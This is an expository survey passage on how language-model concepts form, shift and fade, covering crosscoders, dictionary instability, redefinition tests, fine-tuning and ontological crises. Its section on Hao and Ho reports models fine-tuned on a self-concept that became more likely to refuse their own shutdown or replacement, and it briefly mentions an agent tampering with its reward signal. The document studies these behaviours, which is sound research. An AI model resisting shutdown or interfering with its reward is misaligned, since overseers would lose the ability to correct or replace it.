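To follow a concept through training, researchers compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network at different moments. If they fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, they then have to work out which feature in one corresponds to which in another. A crosscoder avoids this by using one dictionary for all the checkpoints. For a set of checkpoints *c*, it computes

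f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

and training lowers

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ‖W_dec,c,i‖

All the checkpoints process the same text, and each feature has a single level of activity for that text but a separate direction in each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activity, the penalty shrinks the feature's direction in that checkpoint towards zero, so the length of the direction indicates how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

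Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layer of three language models with about a billion weights each. The models were Pythia, the multilingual BLOOM, and OLMo, which trained for much longer than Pythia. They chose checkpoints around the moments when accuracy or internal activity changed most, and compared two or three at a time. Pythia and OLMo had to choose the right verb in 3,577 examples, such as "has" or "have" after "The octopi".

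After 128 million tokens of training, Pythia did little better than guessing, with an accuracy of about 50 per cent. Its accuracy was above 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and stayed there until training ended at 286 billion.

To find out which features mattered for this task and when, Bayazit and colleagues defined the Relative Indirect Effect:

RelIE(i, c) = |IE(i, c)| / Σ_c′ |IE(i, c′)|

IE(i, c) is the indirect effect of feature *i* at checkpoint *c*, and the sum runs over all the checkpoints compared. If switching off a feature changes m by 0.6 at one checkpoint, 0.3 at the next and 0.1 at the last, its values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Switching off thousands of features one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how small changes in a feature alter m. For the most important features, they also measured the effects directly by switching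 each feature off. The two methods ranked these features in nearly the same order, with average correlations of about 0.95 for both Pythia and OLMo.

### Features that fade and features that appear late

The table gives the Relative Indirect Effects of some of Pythia's features after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, rounded.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
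| the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word fragment "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the fragment "man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model first relied on particular words and word fragments, and later on broader grammatical groups. A fragment such as "-ists" is a fair clue that a noun is plural, but it appears in few nouns. The people who described the features did not know the features' scores, so they are less likely to have read the pattern into the texts.

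The concepts also kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Many of the 100 most important features mattered almost exclusively at either 4 billion or 286 billion tokens, although the model did about equally well at both points. This is not very surprising, since accuracy measures only whether the right verb is more probable than the wrong one. The training objective covers every token in the text and also rewards the model for giving the right token a higher probability.

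As BLOOM trained, features shared across languages replaced some features for a single language. After 6 billion training tokens, the model had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. By 341 billion, more of the ten most important features for agreement were the same across English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages concerned punctuation and brackets.

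OLMo's results are a reason not to generalize from Pythia's history. Like Pythia, OLMo developed broader features later, such as one for plural nouns that describe people by their jobs or attributes. But its feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints compared. Some of its features for line breaks, which hardly seem abstract, mattered only at the end.

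The Relative Indirect Effect uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 0.5 for each and looks unchanged. It also measures effects on the model's answers, which depend on the output weights. A feature that already represented whether the subject was singular or plural early in training would score low if the output weights could not yet use it.

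Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, studied when features were present rather than what effect they had. They fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two other Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features were present in the initial random weights and gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, which is within the period when the billion-weight model learned verb agreement. He and colleagues found that Pythia's output weights also reorganised at about this time, between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens. Because these studies measured different things, their agreement on timing is good evidence that many of Pythia's concepts formed in the first 1 or 2 per cent of its training. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also report that features appear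 at clear thresholds, both during training and as models get larger.

More complex features tended to come later in Ge and colleagues' study too, but the tendency was modest. They had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each feature peaked, so complexity would account for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for a few well-understood types. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features detect that a token has occurred before and help predict the token that followed it, which requires information about preceding tokens.

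Ge and colleagues found that most features lasted once they had formed, typically for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. A feature can remain present while losing its influence on verb agreement, so this need not conflict with the turnover that Bayazit and colleagues found. The 60 per cent is a share of checkpoints, not of training time, and 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from the first 10,000 steps, or 7 per cent of training. A feature that formed just after those steps and lasted to the end would be present in only 12 checkpoints, or 38 per cent.

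Most features also turned sharply around step 1,000, leaving their new directions nearly at right angles to their old ones. The crosscoder treats each as the same feature before and after the turn because it responds to the same texts. A researcher who identified features by direction would have concluded that one had disappeared and another had replaced it.

### Different runs give different dictionaries

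All these histories assume that the dictionary lists the network's own features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same network and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by comparing the weights that detect features and once by comparing the weights that reconstruct the activity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

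In Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42 per cent of them. In Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to describe. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

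Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity and should not be read as a complete list of what the network uses. In Carnap's terms, choosing a dictionary would be more like choosing a framework than counting what is there.

The size of the disagreement depends a good deal on the method. Earlier work, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had found that changing the seed made little difference, and Paulo and Belrose report that this work put the overlap in GPT-2 at over 90 per cent. But it used smaller dictionaries and the penalty in the formula above, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK. They found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, with the penalty, and with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026)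 also finds that overlap rises with training, though with a stricter threshold of 0.9 the overlap reached only about 20 per cent after 200 million samples of activity. A low match rate can therefore mean that the autoencoders needed more training.

Gerasimov and colleagues accept that dictionaries differ but argue that the differences matter less than the counts suggest. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time on average. Most features turned up in almost every run or in almost none. Because the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, the researchers switched off four times as many of them when comparing the two groups. This still changed the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable features did.

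Many unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features together occupied much the same part of the space of possible activity in every run, although the individual features did not reappear. Similarly, two maps of the same area can have grids turned 30 degrees from each other. The closest directions in the two grids have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so the maps share no direction at a threshold of 0.9, but a reader can locate every town on either map.

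This is a good reply to the worry that autoencoders find only noise, but it doesn't show that there is a single correct list, because the network's activity may not favour one grid over the other.

### Features that split or absorb one another

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts differently. A larger dictionary may replace one general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one on some inputs, which they call absorption. In an example Paulo and Belrose take from Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary has one feature for words that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion", and the general feature may not activate on "lion" even though it applies.

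The penalty on active features causes this. Suppose that "starts with L" and the rest of what the model represents about "lion" are two directions at right angles, each of length 1. Using a separate feature for each adds 2 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. A single "lion" feature that combines both has length √2, by Pythagoras, and adds only about 1.4. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty, in which the L feature is inactive on "lion", although the network itself may treat "lion" like any other word that starts with L.

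Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that the features of sparse autoencoders are not canonical units, the basic parts that any good analysis of the network would find. As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise their work, features vary with the size of the dictionary, and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that it could break those features down into more specific parts. A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth than a smaller one. A few broad features may be enough to find out whether a model distinguishes birds from fish, but tracing the cause of one strange answer may require a much finer dictionary.

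### Saying that a concept has vanished

Given these disagreements, a change in one entry of one dictionary is weak evidence that a concept vanished during training. An entry for words that start with L could stop activating on more and more of those words as more specific features absorb it, even though the model still represents the first letter as well as before. A crosscoder may also split one lasting concept into an early and a late entry. Ge and colleagues argue that this should be uncommon because it would waste space in the dictionary, but they saw very active features split into several with slightly different patterns.

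The Pythia results show why it helps to have more than one dictionary. The late feature for nouns formed from verbs came from the crosscoder for three checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to only the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, and none of the important features they could describe in it responded to such nouns. The feature may have been among those they couldn't describe, or ranked lower in importance. The late feature for prepositions appeared in both crosscoders, so the evidence for its history is stronger.

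The fading of word fragments also calls for caution, because fragment detectors seem to be among the features least likely to reappear in another dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found, in a different, fully trained model, that 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. The general shift from fragments to broader groups is better supported than the disappearance of any one fragment, because it does not depend on a single dictionary entry.

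A feature that seems to have been dropped can also return later in training. The Relative Indirect Effect of the feature for "man" fell from 0.52 to 0.01 and then rose to 0.46. If Bayazit and colleagues had stopped measuring at 4 billion tokens, the model would have seemed to have dropped the concept.

A stronger case that a concept had vanished would combine several methods. The concept should disappear from dictionaries trained with different seeds and sizes. A controlled probe that detected it at the earlier checkpoint should fail at the later one, even after researchers refit the probe to allow for a change in the concept's direction. If the claim is only that the concept has stopped mattering, the probe may still succeed, but ablating the whole group of related directions should make no difference on a wide range of tasks.

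### Concepts without a human name

Some of the features researchers find have no obvious description. In one comparison of three BLOOM checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues found six features that were important for grammar only at the last checkpoint. They could describe just one, which responded to punctuation and brackets. The other five might be mixtures created by the crosscoder, ordinary concepts that better annotators would recognise, or concepts that people do not have.

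Pierucci and colleagues call concepts of this last kind xeno-representations: distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. Researchers could know where such a representation is, which texts activate it and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what it represents.

One hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. The description "something overturns an expectation" roughly fits all four, but the model might be using a more precise relation that we have no word for.

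A missing word does not by itself show that a concept is missing. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers call both "blue" but can see and describe the difference. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in the case where even a longer description would not help.

They support this possibility with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. Every description in words, formulas or code is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle number all the descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a network has infinitely many possible internal states, the ways of dividing those states into two groups are too numerous to list like this, so some divisions have no finite description.

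Pierucci and colleagues point out two limits of their argument. First, most of these divisions are arbitrary, and the network doesn't use them. Second, real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of states, N, and there are 2^N ways to divide them. One could describe any of these divisions by listing the states on one side, although the list might be impossibly long.

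Another problem is that the argument proves the existence only of divisions that no procedure could pick out. If researchers can locate a representation, the procedure they use is already a finite description of it, so these divisions cannot be the representations that Pierucci and colleagues hope to find. The argument would also apply to a thermometer whose mercury can stand at infinitely many heights, and nobody thinks a thermometer has concepts beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that whether a trained network has such concepts is an empirical question, and their examples are all hypothetical.

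They are more persuasive about why such concepts would be easy to miss. Probes need labels, so they can find only concepts that people already have. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but researchers often judge them by whether people can describe the features they find. Most published features look familiar, but this is therefore weak evidence that most of a model's concepts are familiar. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting with features that recur and have specific effects, and asking only later what those features mean.

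One way to look for what words leave out is to describe a model's activity in words and then try to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Pierucci and colleagues cite an existing method that does this, Natural Language Autoencoders. The reconstruction error measures how much the description lost, though some of the loss may be noise or the result of a poor description.

People could also coin words for machine concepts, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). Pierucci and colleagues coin some provisional names, such as "echoid" for a hypothetical feature that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some aspect of their spelling. This concept is unusual, but they can explain it in ordinary language. If a concept couldn't be explained that way, its name would at first be only a label for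 something researchers had located.

Such a label becomes a concept for people once they can apply it to new cases. Paulo and Belrose score descriptions of features by how well they separate 100 texts that activate a feature from 100 that do not, and researchers could test a coined word similarly. They would teach people the word using examples of texts that do and do not activate the feature, then ask them to sort 200 new texts. People who succeeded would have learned to recognise the concept, even if they could not define it in other words. If everyone failed, the concept might be one that people cannot learn, or the feature might be an accident of one dictionary. Researchers could guard against the second possibility by first checking that the feature reappears in other dictionaries.

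## Revising a concept that is already in use

The features in Pythia and OLMo changed during pretraining on general text. A model's concepts can also change after pretraining, either within a single conversation, while its weights stay fixed, or through further training on narrower material. A goal stated in terms of the old concepts may then no longer have a clear meaning.

### New neighbours for familiar words

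In *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's representation of a familiar word changes to match an unfamiliar use of it. They placed 16 common words with no obvious connection to one another, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program wandered around the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and listed every word it reached. The researchers then gave the list to the language model Llama 3.1 8B without describing the grid.

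The researchers averaged the model's recent internal activity for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew longer, the 16 points came to form a grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer of the model, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. In a late layer they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

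Plots can mislead, so Park and colleagues also calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activity for word *i*, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. For example, if four words in a row, apple–car–bird–water, are represented by the single numbers 0, 2, 1 and 3, the energy is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, counting each pair once. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy is 3.

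The researchers compared this with the total probability the model gave to permitted next words. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, which suggests that the model represented the grid before it could use it well. In a preliminary test, altering the activity along the plotted directions also changed how well the model predicted the next word.

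The number of words needed for this to happen depends on the size of the grid. The predictions improved slowly at first and then much faster, and the turning point came later for larger grids, following a power law. Park and colleagues suggest a possible reason. If each word is a dot, and a line is added whenever two words appear side by side, there are only small clusters at first, but at some point most of the dots quickly join into one network. They call the analogy loose because their grids were too small to test it properly. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tried five context lengths between 64 and 1,024 tokens. The model gave neighbours and non-neighbours similar scores with short contexts and different scores with longer ones.

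The model could in principle succeed by finding the last place a word occurred and copying the word that came next. On a grid of 25 words, the chance that a given word has already appeared in a list of 50 is about 1 − (24/25)⁵⁰, or 87 per cent. Park and colleagues found that, as the list grew, the model's accuracy followed neither this formula nor the equivalent for a system that needs to see each word twice. The later study also concluded that the model was not relying on copying alone.

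The new arrangement did not always replace the old one. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in the usual order. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a different order, the usual circle still appeared in the two directions of greatest variation in the model's representations, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still followed the new order well when given enough examples.

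### Telling a model that a word has a new meaning

In the grid experiment, the model has to work out the new use from examples. Other researchers have stated the new meaning outright. In a task that Xudong Shen contributed to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a model reads a redefinition, such as that π is now 462, and chooses between an answer that fits the new meaning and one that fits the old. The smallest model in every model series did better than chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance.

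Shen's task tested the idea that larger models are more confident in conventional definitions and so less able to set them aside. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar problem with computer code. The first line of a short Python program swaps the names of two standard functions, "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays text. Models asked to continue the program preferred code that used the names in the familiar way, although the swap had made that code wrong. In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues gave physical constants and units of measurement new values. Larger models again did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers, and rewording the prompt did not solve the problem.

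These results come from old models, so the failure rates may be out of date, but they show that a model can be given a clear definition and still apply the old concept. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, WinoDict, in which the language model PaLM was worse at using a familiar word with a new definition than at using an invented word. PaLM had to learn a definition in both cases, so the familiar word's old meaning probably interfered.

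A more recent experiment had better but fragile results. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave 870 redefinitions to the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For example, they might tell it to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then ask it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray…". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent.

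Goworek and Dubossarsky then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the sentence to complete. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" as instructed, made little difference. "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer "mouse" again. When the instruction was to interpret "mouse" as "letter", adding "The letter eats crumbs" made the model behave much as if it had received the opposite instruction. Without any instruction, these sentences had almost no effect.

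The model therefore seems to treat a stated definition as one piece of evidence about how the text uses a word. This may be reasonable, since a person who heard someone redefine "mouse" and then use it in the ordinary way might also wonder whether the redefinition still applied. Still, anyone who redefines a term for a model should check that the rest of the text is consistent with the new meaning.

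### Whether the concept itself has changed

Revising a concept means changing which cases it covers or what follows from applying it. In the grid experiment, the model comes to predict different words after "apple", which resembles revision but may not be it. A football coach explaining a move at dinner can use the salt cellar to stand for the goalkeeper, and the players will understand what it means when he slides it to the left without revising their concept of salt.

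The weekday results suggest that the model does something similar, since the usual order of the days remains in its activity alongside the new one. In the ring experiment, "apple" also stayed near "orange" in the early layers, and the new arrangement lasts only as long as the conversation.

One could test this further by interrupting the list of words to ask whether apples grow on trees. If the model answers as usual, the list has given the word "apple" an extra role without changing the concept of an apple. If the model starts to make mistakes about fruit, the concept has changed for as long as the list is in its context. On the present evidence, "temporary use" is the better description of both the grid experiment and the redefinition tests. The model usually follows the temporary use in the grid experiment, but in many redefinition tests it follows the old concept.

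### What further training changes

A lasting revision normally requires a change in the weights. Engineers often make one by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, used fine-tuning to change what a model's "I" refers to. The word could reasonably refer, for example, to the model's weights, the process currently running, its model family, its goal, or its preferences.

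Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on each of these, producing 25 versions. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it ceases to exist. For a version trained to identify with its weights, for example, the dialogues stated that "I" ceases to exist when those exact weights no longer exist anywhere. They used another model to check that no dialogue expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

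They then described proposals to end one of the five things and leave the others alone, and asked the models whether they would approve. In further tests, they asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self, and whether a model would accept being shut down and replaced by that copy or by an unrelated system. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals to end it, in percentage points | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
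|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| original model, no fine-tuning | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |

Both parts of the definition of revision apply here. The answers about copies show a change in which cases the concept covers. This change is close to what the models were taught, since the dialogues contained statements about what counts as the same self. The refusals go beyond what the models were taught, because no dialogue contained the claim that a model should protect itself. The models did not become more resistant to change in general, since refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons for the things that a version did not identify with.

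Hao and Ho conclude that a purely descriptive statement about the self can produce self-protective behaviour. That seems right, but the dialogues also stated when the model would "end", and human writing often shows people trying to avoid death. The original models had presumably learned this connection already. On that reading, fine-tuning changed what "me" covers, and the models applied the existing consequences of calling something "me" to the new cases. Hao and Ho found a similar pattern when they asked the models to configure a successor. Even the original models nearly always chose to pass on their own preferences, so the tendency predated fine-tuning.

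The study has important limits. The models chose among fixed options in imaginary situations, and nobody tested whether they would act on these choices. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, using a method that adds a small set of adjustments to the weights, and did not test whether the effects would survive further training. They measured the models' answers but not their internal activity, so the models might have learned to say new things about themselves without much change to any internal representation.

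In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol has several synonyms, which are different pairs of lower-level symbols that can express it. The symbols in those pairs have synonyms of their own, and so on down to the visible tokens. A model that has learned the grammar gives synonyms nearly the same internal representation. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on texts that used only some of the synonyms, in one case three out of six.

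The models soon stopped producing the other three, whose share of choices fell from about half to almost zero. But the internal representations of the dropped synonyms stayed close to those of the remaining ones, and when a dropped synonym appeared in a text, the models could still use it to predict what came next. Similarly, someone who has stopped saying "wireless" for a radio can still understand an older relative who says it. The representations began to separate only after orders of magnitude more training.

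The two changes have different causes. At the start of fine-tuning, the model's output differs from the new texts, and this error pushes the weights in a definite direction. Choices lower in the grammar change sooner because they are more strongly connected to individual tokens and so produce a stronger error signal. The time a choice takes to change grows as m^(ℓ/2), where *m* is the number of synonyms kept and ℓ is the level of the choice. With three synonyms kept, a choice at level 4 takes about 5.2 times (3^1.5) as long to change as one at level 1.

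Once the output matches the new texts, random variation in the updates still makes the weights drift. The dropped synonyms never appear in these texts, so training doesn't correct the model when their representations drift apart from the others. If this explanation is right, halving the learning rate, which is the size of the steps that training takes, should double the time needed to change the output, because steady movement in one direction takes twice as many steps when each is half as long. It should quadruple the time needed to change the representations, because random drift typically takes four times as many of these shorter steps to cover the same distance. Luo and colleagues found both relationships in their models.

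In terms of the definition of revision, what follows from the concept changes first, and the cases it covers change much later. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the model no longer treated the dropped expressions as synonyms, although internally it still did. The grammar is artificial, but Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

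Fine-tuning can affect some concepts more than others. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) examined how well models represent the sensory side of word meanings. Fine-tuning considerably changed the ranking of words from best to worst represented, rather than improving them all by a similar amount. But training in a question-and-answer format left the existing representations mostly unchanged.

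### Goals stated in the old concepts

When Hao and Ho's models came to use "me" for different things, they also protected different things. A similar problem arises for any system whose goals refer to its concepts. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent with an explicit model of the world and a utility function, which scores each state in that model by how good it is. If the agent then adopts a better model with different states, the new states have no scores, so the agent cannot tell which to aim for. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the full set of kinds and variables that a system uses to describe the world.

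His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, so its goal refers to things that may not appear in its new model.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal through what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since its sensors remain the same. De Blanc rejects this because people normally care about the world and not about the signal. An agent with such a goal might also interfere with the signal. He proposes translating the utility function instead:

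1. Write each model as a set of tables. For each action *x*, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A table *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.
2. Look for a map φ that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. Look for a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes the other way, though it need not exactly reverse the first.
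3. Choose the two maps that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible.
4. Give each new state the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

The third step amounts to making this sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term compares predicting an action's effect directly in the new model with translating the agent's state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back. The second term does the same for observations, and the other two swap the roles of the models.

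De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. His program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496.

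The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, and the translation preserves that goal. The method becomes arbitrary for some other goals. The first row of the table is de Blanc's case, and the other rows apply his map to different goals.

| Goal in the old model | Old values, left to right | New values, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| stand in the third place | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
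| prefer the second place, avoid the third | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.007, −1, 0 |

In the last row, the agent slightly prefers the middle of the corridor (0.503) to either end (0.496). Nothing in the corridor supports this preference. Each corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map would fit equally well, and it would make the agent slightly prefer the ends. The program made small improvements from random starting points and found several solutions that it could not improve further. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs, but another search might have ended with a different map.

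A more precise search would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the programmers gave the old fourth place a value of 1 because they wanted the agent to stand three steps from the left end, perhaps under a lamp. In the new model, that place is still fourth but is no longer the right end. The goal of standing there and the goal of standing at the right end both have the values 0, 0, 0, 1 in the old model, so no method that uses only those values can tell them apart. "Green" and "grue" raise the same problem. De Blanc mentions that someone might expect the agent to stand one step from the right end, though he finds this less plausible. He describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

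### Which concepts can be translated

It would help the agent to know in advance that a concept would carry over to its next model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them differently. Each explains what it observes using a latent variable, which is something in its model that it does not observe directly. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

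The theorem makes two assumptions. First, Alice and Bob divide some of what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probabilities:

P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ]

where Mᴬ and Mᴮ are their models. They may disagree about everything else. Second, each agent's latent Λ accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

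Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ therefore gives it no further information about X₂.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy. Each part of the observations must be enough to determine the latent without the other:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent with both properties is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a container. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions, either region is enough to work out the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once someone knows it, the details of one region give practically no information about the details of the other, so it also mediates.

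The proof starts with the case where Alice's latent is redundant, meaning that each part of the observations carries the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so it must contain that information too. The converse assumes that Alice's latent can be worked out from every latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which mediates because once he knows X₁, seeing it again cannot tell him anything about X₂. He could equally choose X₂. Alice's latent can therefore be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

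Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree. Once she has seen the second batch of flips, her uncertainty about the first result averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

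Many pairs of observations have no useful exact natural latent. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and the towns have the same weather on nine days out of ten. All four combinations of wet and dry occur, so the only variable that anyone could always work out from either town's weather alone is a constant, which cannot explain why the towns usually agree. Taking the first town's weather as the latent does not help much, because the second town's weather still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Alice might explain the pattern with a regional weather system, but she could not be sure that Bob's model contained anything equivalent.

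The goal of de Blanc's physicist agent can survive the change to quantum physics if its programmers define that goal through temperature as a natural latent, and not through the movement of atoms. For the theorem to apply, the new model must make the same predictions as the old one about the two regions of gas, and must have some latent that accounts for the connection between them. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, so the agent would still have to find it.

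The corridor case is harder because the two models make different predictions. An agent that starts at the left end and keeps moving right expects to see the right end after three moves under the old model and after four under the new one. The theorem does not apply to those observations, and it gives no guarantee for a goal such as standing in the third place.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many systems will tend to form natural latents on their own. A natural latent contains the least information that still accounts for the connection between two sets of observations, so it should suit a system that has to predict one from the other with limited capacity. The theorem does not prove that systems will form them. To test this in a trained network, researchers would need to find a variable that satisfies both conditions for a natural latent in the training data, then check whether the network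 represents it.

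## Dropping concepts that have stopped being useful

A system that adds and revises concepts but never deletes any will eventually hold many that it doesn't need. These slow the system down, because it usually has to check that a concept doesn't apply before it can ignore it. In the 1980s, researchers built planning programs that learned from their own experience, and found that some of them became slower as they learned more.

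### The utility problem

One of these programs was PRODIGY, which solved problems such as stacking blocks and scheduling jobs in a workshop. It searched through possible sequences of actions, then analysed its successes and failures to produce rules for later searches. A rule might stop it from picking up a block that it would immediately have to put down. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, noted that the total benefit of applying such knowledge must exceed the total effort of testing whether it applies. Researchers call it the utility problem when learned rules make a program worse. Steven Minton examined this problem further in *Quantitative results concerning the utility of explanation-based learning* (1990).

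Utility here means the time a rule saves, averaged over all problems:

utility = average saving × frequency of use − average cost of checking

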